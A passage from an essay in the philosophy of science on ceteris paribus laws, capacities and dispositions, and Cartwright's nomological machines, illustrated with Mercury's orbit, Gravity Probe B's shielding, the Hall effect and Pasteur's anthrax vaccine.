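Near equilibrium, Truesdell's complaint now looks too harsh. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) gives the example of two thermoelectric effects that scientists discovered separately: a temperature difference produces a voltage, and an electric current carries heat. Onsager's result connects their coefficients, L₁₂ and L₂₁. *Multi-Carrier Thermal Transport in Electronic and Energy Conversion Devices* (2025) applies the same scheme to the Soret effect and to the creep of a fluid along an unevenly heated surface. A magnetic field changes the relation between L₁₂ and L₂₁ in a way the theory specifies. Truesdell's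 complaint still partly applies, though. *Extended Onsager's variational principle for nonlinear chemical reaction kinetics in active matter* (2026) requires researchers to check the symmetry for the forces and flows they have chosen.

The theory also leaves the size of the cross-effect open. The second law of thermodynamics limits it, since L₁₂² cannot exceed L₁₁L₂₂, but someone who knows only Fick's law and the law of heat conduction cannot calculate L₁₂. One can, however, measure it with only one cause present, by heating one side of a uniform mixture and seeing how much of the substance begins to flow. The two laws did not fully describe what a temperature difference does on its own, and once someone completes that description, the separate effects add up as Mill described.

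This works only for small departures from equilibrium. Further away, as *Reduction of Complex Dynamics in Far-from-equilibrium Systems* (2025) sets out, the flows depend on products of the forces, with new coefficients for each product. Onsager's symmetry does not generally carry over to these coefficients. *Longitudinal Nonreciprocal Charge Transport with Time Reversal Symmetry* (2026) shows that it does not constrain steady electric currents that depend on the square of the field and dissipate energy. Cartwright's pessimism is much better founded here. With one such product, the flow of matter becomes

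J₁ = L₁₁X₁ + L₁₂X₂ + MX₁X₂,

where M is a further coefficient. The last term vanishes whenever either force is zero, so no experiment on one force at a time can detect it. Suppose the first force alone produces a flow of 2 units and the second alone a flow of 3, while the last term contributes −4 when both are present. Someone who had measured each effect separately, with perfect accuracy, would predict a flow of 5 units, and the actual flow would be 1.

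## Laws read as statements about capacities

The wrong prediction of 5 units came from assuming that each force contributes the same flow when combined with others as it does alone. Physicists make this kind of assumption whenever they use what they learned about an isolated system to explain one that is not isolated, and it works in much of physics. Cartwright came to think that making this assumption commits them to capacities, which are stable powers of things to contribute to an effect. A thing keeps its capacity even when other causes mask the result. Many philosophers speak of dispositions instead, and their usual example is fragility, which a glass has even while it sits safely in a cupboard.

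If laws state what things have the power to do, interference no longer makes them false. A jammed spring still has the power to stretch 5 cm under a 5-newton weight, and will do so once someone frees it. Mill similarly wrote that heavy bodies *tend* to fall.

*All Else Being Equal* (Lipton 1999) points out that this reading also helps with laws that have no instances. No planet moves in an exact ellipse, because other planets pull on it. If an exclusive hedge limits Kepler's law to planets free of such pulls, the law describes something that never happens, whereas a law about a power applies to every planet all the time.

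Lipton also argued that even a complete list of disturbing factors would not make a hedged law strict. Suppose someone lists every way a spring can be jammed or damaged, without using words for forces or powers. "Every spring that meets these conditions stretches 5 cm" would then be true, but only by accident, like the statement about gold spheres, because the list would have had to be different if events had gone slightly differently. This argument depends on excluding words for forces. Earman and colleagues replaced Lange's endless list for the metal bar with the absence of external stresses, and Lipton allowed that his argument might not apply to a condition stated in such terms.

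### From the ideal case to the mixed one

Cartwright gave her main argument for capacities in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989). To study one factor, scientists remove all the others so that it shows its full effect. They then use the result to explain situations where the other factors are present. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cartwright argued that this makes sense only if the factor has a fixed capacity "that it carries with it from situation to situation". Otherwise, scientists would learn only what happens in ideal conditions.

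Hüttemann (1998), in *Laws and Dispositions*, reconstructed the argument using a textbook calculation. The two atoms of a carbon monoxide molecule vibrate along the line between them, and the molecule also rotates. Physicists treat it as a rotator combined with an oscillator. They describe each as if the other were absent and then add the results:

H = H(rotator) + H(oscillator)

Each Hamiltonian, H, represents the energy of a system and determines how the system behaves under the Schrödinger equation. On the usual view, a law applies to a system only if the system behaves as the law describes. Then only the law for the combined rotator and oscillator applies to the molecule, and it is puzzling that the laws for isolated rotators and isolated oscillators help.

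Hüttemann concludes that the laws for rotators and oscillators describe dispositions, which the parts of the molecule keep when they are together. One could instead say that the law for rotators is nearly true of the molecule because the oscillator contributes little, but then the law for oscillators is not nearly true, since the rotator contributes a lot by comparison. One could also say that there is only the combined law. Hüttemann agrees that this law turns into the law for rotators when the other term is zero, but in the molecule neither term is zero.

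The example is weaker than it looks. Hüttemann adds in a later paper, *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics* (2014), that nobody can measure the spectral lines that the rotator would produce by itself. But when the molecule changes its rotation and not its vibration, the oscillator's energy is the same before and after, so it cancels out of the energy difference and leaves the rotator's own line. Radio astronomers find carbon monoxide in space by such a line, at 115 gigahertz. The vibration shifts the line by about half a per cent in a real molecule, but not at all in the simple model, where the energies just add.

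The two charged balls suit the argument better because their motion reveals neither the attraction nor the repulsion. But someone who accepts component forces can explain the case more simply by saying that the gravitational force itself carries over from the ideal case. Cartwright's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already share her doubts about component forces.

### Finks and antidotes

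Hüttemann offers one of the two main ways to state laws in terms of dispositions. He replaces "other things being equal, all As behave in a certain way" with "all As are disposed to behave in that way". The new statement is a strict law because every A has the disposition, even when it behaves differently.

Bird (2005), in *The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws*, keeps laws about behaviour and derives them from dispositions. A disposition D has a stimulus S and a manifestation M. For a fragile glass, these are being struck and breaking. On the simplest account, a thing has D exactly when it would show M if it underwent S. It follows that

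for every x, if x has D and undergoes S, then x shows M,

which is a strict law. But Bird accepts that the simple account is false, because there are two ways for a thing to have a disposition, undergo the stimulus and still not show the manifestation.

A fink removes the disposition before it can act. Suppose an object is brittle only because it is cold, and a device heats it the instant someone strikes it. The object is brittle when struck but loses its brittleness before it can break. An antidote leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. Someone who has taken an antidote to arsenic may swallow arsenic and stay well, although the arsenic is still poisonous. If the medicine works by reacting with the arsenic to make it harmless, philosophers would class it as a fink, though a doctor would still call it an antidote.

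Bird therefore adds an exclusive hedge to the law, "so long as D's finks and antidotes are absent". He counts this in favour of the view, because it explains why there are hedged laws and what their hedges exclude. In 2005 he left open whether any disposition is free of finks and antidotes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2007 he held that fundamental dispositions have few or none and so give rise to strict laws, while less fundamental ones, such as being poisonous, give rise only to hedged laws.

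A jam is an antidote because it stops the spring from stretching without removing its disposition to stretch. Bird's law about stretching therefore needs a hedge to exclude jams, while Hüttemann's law about the disposition to stretch does not. Heat is more of a problem for Hüttemann because a hot spring is disposed to stretch further than 5 cm, so "all springs of this make are disposed to stretch 5 cm" has exceptions. In *Can Capacities Rescue Us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?*, Schrenk argues that laws about things that can lose their dispositions need a hedge that cannot be built into a disposition. However, Hüttemann mainly defends his reading for fundamental physics, where this matters less because an electron cannot lose its charge the way a spring can lose its stiffness.

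### Can a hidden power explain what happened?

Earman and Roberts object that a power does not explain an outcome it may not have been strong enough to produce. For example, gravity's power to pull the charged balls together does not explain why they stay where they are.

Hüttemann replies that no single power has to explain the behaviour by itself. The explanation cites the power to attract, the power to repel, and a law of composition, which states what happens when both are present. He calls a disposition partially manifest when it contributes in this way to the behaviour of a larger system. The law of composition specifies the contribution exactly, so the idea of a power that is present but hidden is not vague. Where the parts also affect one another, as the ions in a crystal do, physicists add a term for the interaction.

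This answers the objection wherever scientists have such laws. Hüttemann admits that chemistry and biology probably have no strict ones, though he thinks local rules of thumb may be enough. Cartwright had neither strict laws nor rules of thumb for her camellias, so knowing the powers of rich soil and of heat would not have told her whether a particular plant would live. She may still have been right that the heat killed the plants that died, but something besides the two powers must have justified her confidence, such as experience with other plants.

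### Lipton's objection

Lipton raised a more serious difficulty for his own view. He called it "Hume's revenge", after David Hume, who thought that we observe only regularities and never the powers behind them. Calling a glass fragile means, roughly, that it would break if dropped. But it would not break if it landed on a cushion, so one has to add "other things being equal". If nobody can spell out this hedge for a law, nobody can do so for the corresponding disposition either, so restating the law in terms of dispositions does not solve the problem.

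Schrenk shows how this happens with Coulomb's law. Suppose one rewrites the law to say that two charged bodies at a distance r have the capacity to exert a force of kq₁q₂/r² on each other. One then has to say when they exert it. If being at that distance is enough, they always exert it, and the word "capacity" adds nothing to the original law.

The next attempt is to treat the distance as the trigger, so that any two charged bodies have the capacity to exert this force *when they are* at a distance r from each other. But the charged balls are at such a distance, and according to Cartwright the force does not occur, because the balls also have mass. So it must be a capacity to exert the force when nothing interferes, which brings back the ceteris paribus qualification.

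Schrenk prefers to treat the force itself as the capacity, which is then always present and manifests as an acceleration. This fits how physicists add component forces, which would be odd if the forces were not there. But another force can prevent the acceleration, so this version needs a hedge too.

Cartwright would object to tying a capacity to one kind of effect. In her example, the repulsion between two electrons brings them closer together. The first electron stays fixed and drives the second into a magnetic field, which bends its path until it returns from a shielded side and stops closer than it started. Schrenk answers that anyone who believes in a capacity must provide some way of identifying it. The example does not seem to rule this out, because if the capacity is a force that depends on charge and distance, the magnet and the shield can account for the unusual motion.

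Lipton replies that there must be some solution, because people understand "fragile" without a list of exceptions. He suggests that words for dispositions work like words for natural kinds. People could talk about gold long before they knew what distinguishes it from other metals, because they had samples and the samples had a common nature. Lipton thinks a Humean can't say the same of the phrase "cases where nothing interferes", because those cases have no common nature and, for many laws, there are none to serve as samples. The comparison with natural kinds explains how "fragile" can have a definite meaning that nobody can fully state, though it is less helpful for predicting whether a particular glass will break.

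Hüttemann tries to state the conditions without mentioning interference. On his account, a disposition shows itself completely when no other factors are present, whether or not they would interfere. Unlike "nothing interferes", this does not simply exclude every case in which the law fails. No system is completely isolated, but experimenters can approach isolation. Hüttemann compares Newton's first law, that a body moves in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it, with an invented law that every body rotates unless a force acts on it. Weakening the magnetic field around a moving charged particle brings its path closer to a straight line, with no sign that the particle is starting to rotate.

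However, it is not always clear what being "on its own" means. Gravity would still act between two charged bodies alone in the universe. To isolate the electrical disposition, one has to separate charge from mass in thought, as Hüttemann separates a molecule's rotation from its vibration. Relating the isolated disposition to real bodies then requires knowing how electrical and gravitational effects combine. Hüttemann's answer to Lipton therefore depends on laws of composition, as did his answer to Earman and Roberts.

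### The status of the law of composition

If every law describes dispositions, the rule for adding forces must describe a disposition too. Dispositions can fail to manifest, so a further law would be needed for what the rule contributes when something interferes with it. That law would describe another disposition, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this regress mainly against views like Bird's, which base every law on dispositions.

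Hüttemann can stop the regress because he takes the composition laws of fundamental physics to be strict. A defender of Bird could say that the rule describes a disposition with no finks or antidotes, so no further law is needed. In both cases, the explanation of why the balls don't move depends on an exceptionless law about how things actually combine, which is the kind of law Earman and colleagues think physics has.

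Cartwright rejects this solution. In her *Introduction* to a discussion of her book *The Dappled World*, she writes that the evidence for rules of composition also comes only from situations in which physicists know how to represent everything relevant. She therefore keeps the hedge on these rules and thinks that some situations may have no rule at all. This avoids the regress, but capacities then only move the hedge from the law of gravitation to the rule for combining gravity with other influences.

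### What experiments take for granted

Cartwright also argued for capacities from the way scientists design experiments, in *Aristotelian natures and the modern experimental method*, a chapter of *The Dappled World*. Physicists test general relativity on one very particular apparatus, such as the orbiting gyroscopes of Gravity Probe B, and draw conclusions about other kinds of systems. Cartwright argued that they can do this because they have removed or allowed for everything else with the power to turn the gyroscopes, and so see how the effect under test operates by its nature.

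To do this, the physicists must know in advance what to remove. Cartwright argued that they could not learn this from laws about regular behaviour. The most general laws contain too little information about particular materials. Detailed laws about particular arrangements contain more, but their factors are too entangled for the physicists to tell which will matter in a new design.

Earman and colleagues answer that ordinary laws can do all this. The experimenters already know laws that relate charge, friction and other factors to the turning of a gyroscope. They keep the influence of each factor close to zero and attribute any remaining turning to the effect under test. They have to assume that they have overlooked no relevant factor, but on Cartwright's account they would likewise have to assume that they have overlooked no relevant capacity. If the detailed laws are entangled, the experiment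 is equally hard to design on both views. It may even be harder on Cartwright's, since she denies both that each factor makes a strictly regular contribution and that the contributions combine by a strict rule.

Cartwright also suggested that, without capacities, no one would be justified in inferring from one case to the next. Earman and colleagues reply, following Hume, that even if hidden powers explain what happened, we still have to know that things with the same observable qualities will have the same powers next time. Cartwright holds that scientists always rely on earlier beliefs about capacities. Her critics see no reason why earlier beliefs about regularities would not work just as well.

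They allow talk of capacities but insist that laws and capacities supervene on behaviour, so two worlds could not differ in their laws unless something happened differently in them. They mention David Lewis's theory, on which the laws belong to whichever system of true statements best combines simplicity with strength. One could call those laws attributions of capacities and still hold that they depend entirely on what happens. A physicist could plan and interpret the gyroscope experiment in the same way on either view, so the experiment does not show that capacities are anything over and above behaviour.

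Cartwright's chapter also makes a more modest claim, which this reply does not affect. She claims that knowledge of capacities covers more than knowledge of regularities and is more widely useful, though she does not think it is more certain. Someone who knows that like charges repel can use that fact in a device nobody has built before, for which there are no past regularities to consult. But she thinks scientists need both kinds of knowledge to learn anything new about either, and she adds that anyone who wants to affect the world needs reliable predictions, which require regularities as well as capacities.

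## Nomological machines and shielding

In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, another chapter of *The Dappled World*, Cartwright argues that capacities, the powers things have, lead to regular behaviour only in a suitable arrangement, which she calls a nomological machine. Laws in the traditional sense, as necessary regular associations between properties, describe what such machines do. In her view, these laws hold only while the machines run properly, and "other things being equal" refers to this condition.

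### What makes something a nomological machine

Cartwright defines a nomological machine as a fixed enough arrangement of components with stable enough capacities. When it operates repeatedly in the right kind of environment, and that environment is stable enough, it produces regular behaviour.

A simple example is a vending machine that drops a can when someone puts in a coin. Its components include a coin slot, a motor and the cans, and its capacities include the motor's power to turn. The arrangement matters because the same parts in a heap would do nothing. As Cartwright remarks, resistors and capacitors in a paper bag will not conduct a current. The environment must not contain anything that stops the machine from working, such as a customer who jams the slot. Shielding is whatever keeps such disturbing factors away, like the machine's steel case. Repeated operation is necessary because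 a single event is not a regularity. A seed germinates only once, but many seeds of the same kind can show a regular pattern.

None of this has to be perfect, which is why Cartwright keeps adding "enough". Coins are more or less worn, cans sit in slightly different places, and customers push the coin in differently, but the can still drops. The acceptable amount of variation depends on the regularity. As the motor ages and slows down, "a can drops out" remains true, but "a can drops out after exactly two seconds" does not.

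This definition could be circular. If "stable enough" just means "stable enough for the regular behaviour to occur", the definition amounts only to the claim that regular behaviour occurs when conditions allow it. To avoid this, we have to be able to work out the tolerances from what we know about the parts, without waiting to see whether the machine works.

### Kepler's ellipse as a product

Cartwright's main example from nature is Kepler's first law, that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The components are the Sun, of mass M, and one planet, of mass m, which attract each other with a force of GMm/r². The arrangement is their distance and relative velocity at some starting time. The shielding condition is that nothing else, such as another massive body, disturbs the motion.

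The ellipse follows from these facts and Newton's second law. Because the force always points at the Sun, the planet's angular momentum per unit of mass, h, stays constant. If φ is the planet's angle around the Sun and u = 1/r, the second law becomes

d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h²

(ignoring the planet's mass, which is tiny compared with the Sun's). The right-hand side is constant only because the force follows an inverse-square law. The solution is

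r = (h²/GM) / (1 + e cos φ),

which describes an ellipse when e is less than 1. Since cos φ repeats every 360 degrees, the planet's closest point to the Sun, its perihelion, lies in the same direction on every orbit.

For Mercury, Jupiter's pull adds a small term to the equation. Mercury then has to travel slightly more than 360 degrees from one perihelion to the next, so its ellipse slowly turns. *Einstein's perihelion formula and its generalization* (2025) gives the standard value for Jupiter's contribution as 153.58 arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree each) per century. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in that time, so the shift is 0.37 arcseconds per orbit. Over a century, the perihelion moves some 34,000 km, or seven times Mercury's diameter.

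Nothing blocks gravity, so Mercury's only shield against Jupiter is distance. Jupiter's pull on Mercury is nearly 200,000 times weaker than the Sun's. Jupiter accelerates Mercury and the Sun almost equally, so only the difference disturbs Mercury's orbit, and that difference is less than a millionth of the Sun's pull.

However, better shielding would not make the ellipse exact. Mercury's perihelion shifts by about 575 arcseconds a century, and roughly 43 of these come from general relativity, which corrects Newton's law of gravitation. So Mercury's ellipse would turn even if Mercury and the Sun were alone in the universe. A Newtonian machine would produce an exact ellipse, but the real Sun and Mercury are only approximately such a machine.

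### Including a disturbance or ruling it out

*Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them* (Pemberton and Cartwright, 2014) describes two ways to deal with a disturbance. One can add Jupiter, the other planets and perhaps some comets to the machine's components, or keep the simple machine and exclude the other bodies in the law's ceteris paribus hedge.

Extending the machine makes the predictions more accurate, but it complicates the model and leaves fewer cases that fit it. Only one known system has the Sun's mass and these eight planets at these distances, so we can learn little about planets elsewhere from Mercury's figure of 575 arcseconds. By contrast, the two-body ellipse is roughly right for a great many planets, moons and double stars. Using the hedge to exclude disturbances keeps this generality, but then the law has no exact instances, as Lipton noted. To apply it to Mercury,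 one has to add that the disturbances are small.

Adding only some of the disturbing factors can make a prediction worse. *And if Vulcan was a primordial black hole of planetary-mass ?* (2025) calculates that Jupiter alone would turn the orbit of Venus by about 661 arcseconds a century, while the Earth alone would turn it by about 611 in the opposite direction. Together they turn it by only 42. Someone who extended the machine to include only Jupiter would be much further from this figure than someone who ignored both planets.

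### Gravity Probe B

Gravity Probe B shows how far engineers can go in excluding disturbances. The satellite carried four gyroscopes to test general relativity, which predicts that a gyroscope's axis will slowly drift relative to the distant stars. The Earth's mass causes geodetic drift by curving spacetime, and its rotation causes frame-dragging drift by pulling spacetime around with it. In *Gravity Probe B*, Everitt, DeBra and colleagues (2011) give predicted drifts of 6,606.1 milliarcseconds a year (geodetic) and 39.2 milliarcseconds a year (frame-dragging) for the satellite's polar orbit at a height of 642 km. The smaller angle is about the width of a human hair seen from half a kilometre away. The two drifts are at right angles in a polar orbit, so the team could measure them separately.

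Anything else that turned the gyroscopes could hide these drifts. Each gyroscope was a quartz sphere 38 mm across, with a thin coating of niobium, and it spun about 80 times a second without touching its housing. If it were the size of the Earth, its highest mountain would rise only 3 metres above its deepest valley. Everitt, Muhlfelder and colleagues (2015), in *The Gravity Probe B test of general relativity*, describe the protection around the spheres:

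- Superconducting shields kept out the Earth's magnetic field.
- Liquid helium cooled the instrument to 1.8 degrees above absolute zero, and the gas pressure around the spheres was below 10^-14 torr (air at sea level is at 760).
- Weightlessness reduced the voltage needed to hold a sphere in place from 700 volts to 0.2. This cut the resulting torque, or turning force, by a factor of about ten million.
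- Small thrusters compensated for the drag of thin air and the pressure of sunlight.
- The spacecraft rolled once every 77.5 seconds to average out many of the torques that remained.

The team could calculate how good the components had to be. If a sphere is slightly heavier on one side, any sideways acceleration of the spacecraft makes its axis drift. To keep this drift below a rate Ω of 0.1 milliarcseconds a year, the distance δr between the sphere's centre of mass and its centre of support had to satisfy

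δr/r < 2vΩ/5f,

where r is the sphere's radius, v the speed of its surface and f the sideways acceleration. On the ground, f is the full strength of gravity, and δr would have to be about 10^-19 metres, far less than the width of a proton. With the thrusters working in orbit, f was a hundred billion times smaller, and 11 nanometres was good enough. The actual spheres achieved between 4 and 10 nanometres. Here "fixed enough" has a definite meaning that does not depend on first seeing whether the experiment works. The calculation also shows that better shielding allows less perfect components.

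### The torques nobody expected

The team set limits on 133 possible disturbances and concluded before launch that all of them were negligible. They were wrong about one, which came from patches of slightly different electrical potential on metal surfaces. The team had studied some effects of these patches but had not foreseen how strongly patches on a sphere would interact with patches on its housing. Images taken before launch suggested that the patches were at most a thousandth of a millimetre across, which would have made their torque negligible. Laboratory measurements after launch found patches from a tenth of a millimetre to several centimetres across.

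The patches caused three problems. First, the team had expected each sphere's slight wobble to stay almost unchanged for over a thousand years, but it changed within months, which complicated the calibration. Second, a torque about a thousand times larger than expected acted on any sphere whose axis was out of line with the spacecraft's. Third, the changing wobble sometimes resonated with the spacecraft's roll, and the roll no longer averaged out the torques. The axis could then shift by as much as 100 milliarcseconds within a day or two, more than twice the frame-dragging drift over a whole year.

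Since the team could not rebuild the gyroscopes, they had to model the torques. After the main experiment, they pointed the spacecraft away from its guide star by known angles and measured how quickly each axis drifted. They could then treat the drift in each direction as a sum:

total drift = relativistic drift + k × misalignment + jumps

The misalignment here is the one at right angles to the drift, and k varied with the wobble. Fitting this model to the data from all four gyroscopes took 1,227 parameters. The team tracked the wobble using traces of magnetic field trapped in the spheres. The designers had wanted no trapped field, but without it the team could not have calculated the jumps.

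| Drift (milliarcseconds a year) | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Geodetic | 6,606.1 | 6,601.8 ± 18.3 |
| Frame-dragging | 39.2 | 37.2 ± 7.2 |

Both measurements agree with general relativity. A second method, which avoided modelling the misalignment torque, gave less precise results that were also consistent with the theory. The team had aimed for an error of about 0.5 milliarcseconds a year, but the error for frame-dragging was 14 times that. *Finally, results from Gravity Probe-B* (2011) attributes almost all of this error to the patches. According to Physics Today's *Gravity Probe B concludes its 50 year quest* (2011), the project had taken half a century and cost $760 million.

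The team tried to exclude every disturbance but eventually extended the machine to include one. This reduced its generality in the way Pemberton and Cartwright describe, because the fitted values of k and the sizes of the jumps apply to four particular spheres and would be of little use for another set. The relativistic drift, however, is the same for all four, and the theory predicts it for any ideal gyroscope in that orbit.

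A rival test relied on modelling from the start. Frame-dragging also slowly turns the plane of a satellite's orbit, but the Earth's uneven shape turns it far more, and nothing can shield a satellite from that. Researchers tracked two satellites with lasers and used a detailed model of the Earth's gravity to subtract the effect of its shape. *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (2014) reports that they confirmed frame-dragging to within 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues put the accuracy of such tests at 10 to 30 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for Gravity Probe B. The satellite test did about as well as Gravity Probe B, which tried to exclude every disturbance, because physicists knew enough about the largest disturbance, the Earth's shape, to subtract its effect.

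### What imperfect shielding does to a regularity

Imperfectly shielded machines produce what Cartwright calls "shaky regularities". Jupiter's steady pull on Mercury does little harm to the regularity of its orbit, since it replaces a fixed ellipse with one that turns at a predictable rate. Irregular disturbances are a bigger problem. Pemberton and Cartwright imagine a machine that throws cricket balls over the boundary for catching practice. Wind and rain alter each throw a little, and occasionally a ball hits a woodpigeon and falls short. The rule that pressing the button sends a ball over the boundary is still useful, because the weather's effects are small and collisions are rare. A rule about exactly where the ball will land would be much less reliable.

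The same imperfect shielding can be good enough for one regularity and not for another. The geodetic drift was large enough to be visible in the raw data from all four gyroscopes. The frame-dragging drift was about 170 times smaller, and other effects masked it until the team had modelled them.

Poor shielding can also make apparently identical machines behave differently. One gyroscope jumped three times and another more than two hundred times, although both had the same design. Someone who had flown only the first might have concluded that such jumps are rare.

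### Do the machines need laws?

One objection is that the machines themselves depend on laws. Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, argues that all mechanisms in complex systems rely on stable regularities, but regularities need not rely on mechanisms. A vending machine works reliably only because its motor does, and the motor works reliably only because its magnets and wires do. If every regularity needs a machine, then the regular behavior of these parts needs smaller machines, and so on, either forever or until we reach regularities that no machine produces.

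Cartwright accepts that we use laws to explain how a machine works, but she denies that the most basic of these laws describe regularities. Both sides agree that the law of gravitation does not by itself determine how any body moves. Cartwright regards gravitational attraction as the exercise of a capacity, so she thinks these explanations end with capacities.

Cartwright adds that when physicists calculate how two charged bodies will move, they assume that nothing stops either body from exerting its electrical and gravitational forces, that no other forces act on them, and that everything that affects their motion can be represented as a force. She thinks all three assumptions are about capacities and their exercise, and that nobody can restate them as claims about regular behaviour.

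Cartwright later moved closer to her critics. In *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*, Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten accept that many good mechanistic explanations also deduce the behaviour from general laws. Deriving a planet's elliptical orbit requires Newton's laws as well as a description of the Sun, the planet and their arrangement. Moving in an ellipse just is what it takes for the planet to obey all those laws at once in that arrangement. Cartwright and colleagues leave open whether the laws are strict, hedged or about tendencies.

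This seems right, and it leaves little disagreement about how to derive the ellipse. The remaining dispute is whether the law of gravitation itself describes a regularity. If exerting a force counts as behaviour, as Earman and colleagues hold, then it does, and no machine is needed to produce that regularity. The case for component forces is fairly strong in classical mechanics, so the objection succeeds at least there.

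Cartwright also predicts that behind any reliable regularity we understand, we will find something we can reasonably call a nomological machine. This prediction is hard to test because she counts even a lever as one. There also seem to be exceptions. For example, all electrons have the same charge, and this does not depend on any arrangement or shielding. Cartwright could reply that this fact concerns which capacities electrons have and not how they behave.

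Her claim is more convincing for regular motions, and it does not depend on whether the force laws are strict. If another star of similar mass were as close to the Sun as Jupiter is, the planets would not follow Kepler's ellipses, even if the law of gravitation held exactly.

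## Laboratory phenomena and whether laws hold outside them

The planets follow roughly elliptical paths without human intervention because they happen to be far apart. Many other regularities in physics appear only when someone builds the arrangement that produces them. In *The creation of phenomena* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that experimenters often create the phenomena that theories are about, rather than discovering them in nature as people usually suppose. If Hacking was right, much of the evidence for the laws of physics comes from events that happen only in laboratories, and it is fair to ask how well that evidence supports claims about the world outside them.

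### The Hall effect

One of Hacking's examples dates from 1879, when Edwin Hall, a research student, passed an electric current along a strip of gold leaf between the poles of a magnet. A small voltage appeared across the strip, at right angles to both the current and the magnetic field. The field pushes the moving charges towards one edge until the charge that builds up there pushes back equally hard. In modern notation, the size of the voltage is

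V = IB / (nqt),

where I is the current, B the strength of the field, n the number of mobile charges per cubic metre, q the charge on each, and t the thickness of the strip.

A gold bar 1 mm thick that carries 1 ampere in a field of 1 tesla produces a Hall voltage of about a ten-millionth of a volt. Gold leaf is roughly 10,000 times thinner, so the same current produces about a thousandth of a volt. The tiny voltage in thicker metal is probably why nobody had seen the effect before. According to *Discovery of Hall effect*, Hall's teacher Henry Rowland had already tried almost the same arrangement without success, and a standard work of 1872 described a similar one as showing that there was no such effect.

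Hacking claimed that the Hall effect, at least in its pure form, exists only in apparatus of this kind. He said that no suitable arrangement occurs outside the laboratory, in reply to the objection that the law was there all along. A similar effect does contribute to some natural events, such as the partly sideways flow of electric currents high in the atmosphere near the auroras, but many other processes occur there too. Hacking thought that nature contains only such complicated events, and that people divide them into separate effects, partly in thought and partly by building devices that show one effect at a time.

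This is close to the dispute about component forces. If component forces are real, the sideways push on moving charges is also present in the upper atmosphere, and Hall's strip stopped other influences from hiding it. In that case, Hall created a regular relation between current, field and voltage, but not the force that produces it. Hacking seems to have accepted a similar distinction. Iseda's *Did Hacking Convert?* quotes his 1992 remark that he had thought of experimenters as creating the photoelectric effect "in a pure state", but not as creating electrons. So one can agree that experimenters create phenomena and still think that the same laws hold everywhere.

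### Adjusting theory and apparatus to each other

Hacking's 1992 paper on laboratory science raised a harder problem. Experimenters can change almost anything about an experiment, yet mature laboratory sciences are remarkably stable. Hacking's explanation was that they are self-vindicating, because scientists develop the theories, the equipment and the methods of analysis together until they fit. Martínez (2025), in *Leviathan and the Air Pump*, lists the fifteen elements that Hacking thought scientists could adjust:

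| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Ideas | questions, background knowledge, systematic theory, topical hypotheses, models of the apparatus |
| Things | the target under study, whatever modifies it, detectors, tools, data generators |
| Marks | data, and their assessment, reduction, analysis and interpretation |

When the gyroscopes in Gravity Probe B did not behave as expected, for example, the team added the patch torques to their model of the apparatus and changed their data analysis to match. They left general relativity, the systematic theory, as it was.

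Hacking concluded that the theories of a mature laboratory science are, at most, true of the phenomena its instruments produce. More precise instruments may yield data that do not fit an established theory. Scientists then develop a new theory along with the new instruments, while the old theory remains true of the old data. Hacking did not think a single true theory had to replace both.

If scientists may adjust any of fifteen things until everything agrees, the agreement seems to show little about the world. Hacking wrote of a "tailor-made fit" between ideas, apparatus and observations, and Iseda notes that this sounds much like a denial that theories describe reality. The 1,227 parameters in the Gravity Probe B analysis could raise the same suspicion.

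Hacking answered that the fit has to include material things as well as beliefs. Rowland could have reinterpreted his readings as much as he liked, but the metal would still not have produced a detectable voltage. Scientists can change every element and may still fail to find a combination that works. According to Iseda, Hacking also considered the account compatible with nearly everything that realists and their opponents say about science.

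An argument from Hacking's earlier work on microscopes seems to be a better defence. If two microscopes that work on quite different physical principles show the same pattern of dots, it would be a preposterous coincidence for both to have produced it by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* accepts this argument but points out that it cannot be used when scientists have only one kind of apparatus. Researchers measured frame-dragging with two kinds. The satellites tracked with lasers contained no spinning quartz spheres and had no patch torques to model, yet both methods agreed with general relativity. Adjustments to one instrument cannot easily explain why the other gave a compatible answer.

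Hacking made a related claim about "styles" of scientific thinking, such as statistics or laboratory work. According to Kowalenko (2018), in *Scientific Styles, Plain Truth, and Truthfulness*, Hacking held that a style sets the standards for finding truth in an area, rather than being good because it helps people find truth there. Hacking denied that this was relativism, but Martínez thinks it is unclear whether he could avoid it. The microscope argument is less vulnerable to this worry because it depends on agreement between methods that could easily have disagreed.

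Self-vindication explains well why theory and apparatus match so closely, but it does not establish that the theories are true only of what the apparatus produces. It supports the weaker conclusion that most of the precise evidence for these theories comes from situations that people have arranged to suit the theories.

### What Pasteur had to export

Laboratory results are nevertheless useful elsewhere. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science, thought this was because scientists take the laboratory with them. *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World* (Latour 1999, first published in 1983) uses Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine as an example.

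Anthrax was killing French livestock, apparently at random, and veterinarians blamed a combination of soil, weather and farming methods. Pasteur set up a makeshift laboratory on a farm, learned what the veterinarians knew, and took the anthrax bacillus back to Paris. There he could grow it without competition from other microbes and weaken it to make a vaccine. In 1881 he tested the vaccine publicly on a farm at Pouilly-le-Fort. Almost all the vaccinated animals survived infection with anthrax, while the unvaccinated sheep died.

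Latour stresses that the farm, like others elsewhere in France, had to adopt some of the laboratory's practices before Pasteur's vaccine could work there. People had to disinfect equipment, store the vaccine properly, inject it in the right way at the right times, and keep records. When the Italians changed the procedure, the vaccine failed, and Pasteur checked whether they had followed his instructions. Latour compares scientific facts to trains, which can run only on rails.

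The comparison suits the vaccine better than the disease, because anthrax had been killing sheep for centuries in fields that no scientist had prepared. Pasteur exported the conditions under which vaccinated animals reliably survive, and these did not include everything about his laboratory. Farms kept their own soil, weather and breeds of sheep. Latour adds that people learned of the vaccine's success throughout France only because government offices collected statistics on animal deaths. Those statistics were important as evidence, but the animals' survival did not depend on them.

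Latour's example therefore shows that a reliable result may depend on some of the conditions in which scientists first produced it. It gives no reason to think that laws stop applying to the bacteria or the animals where those conditions are missing.

### A banknote in the wind

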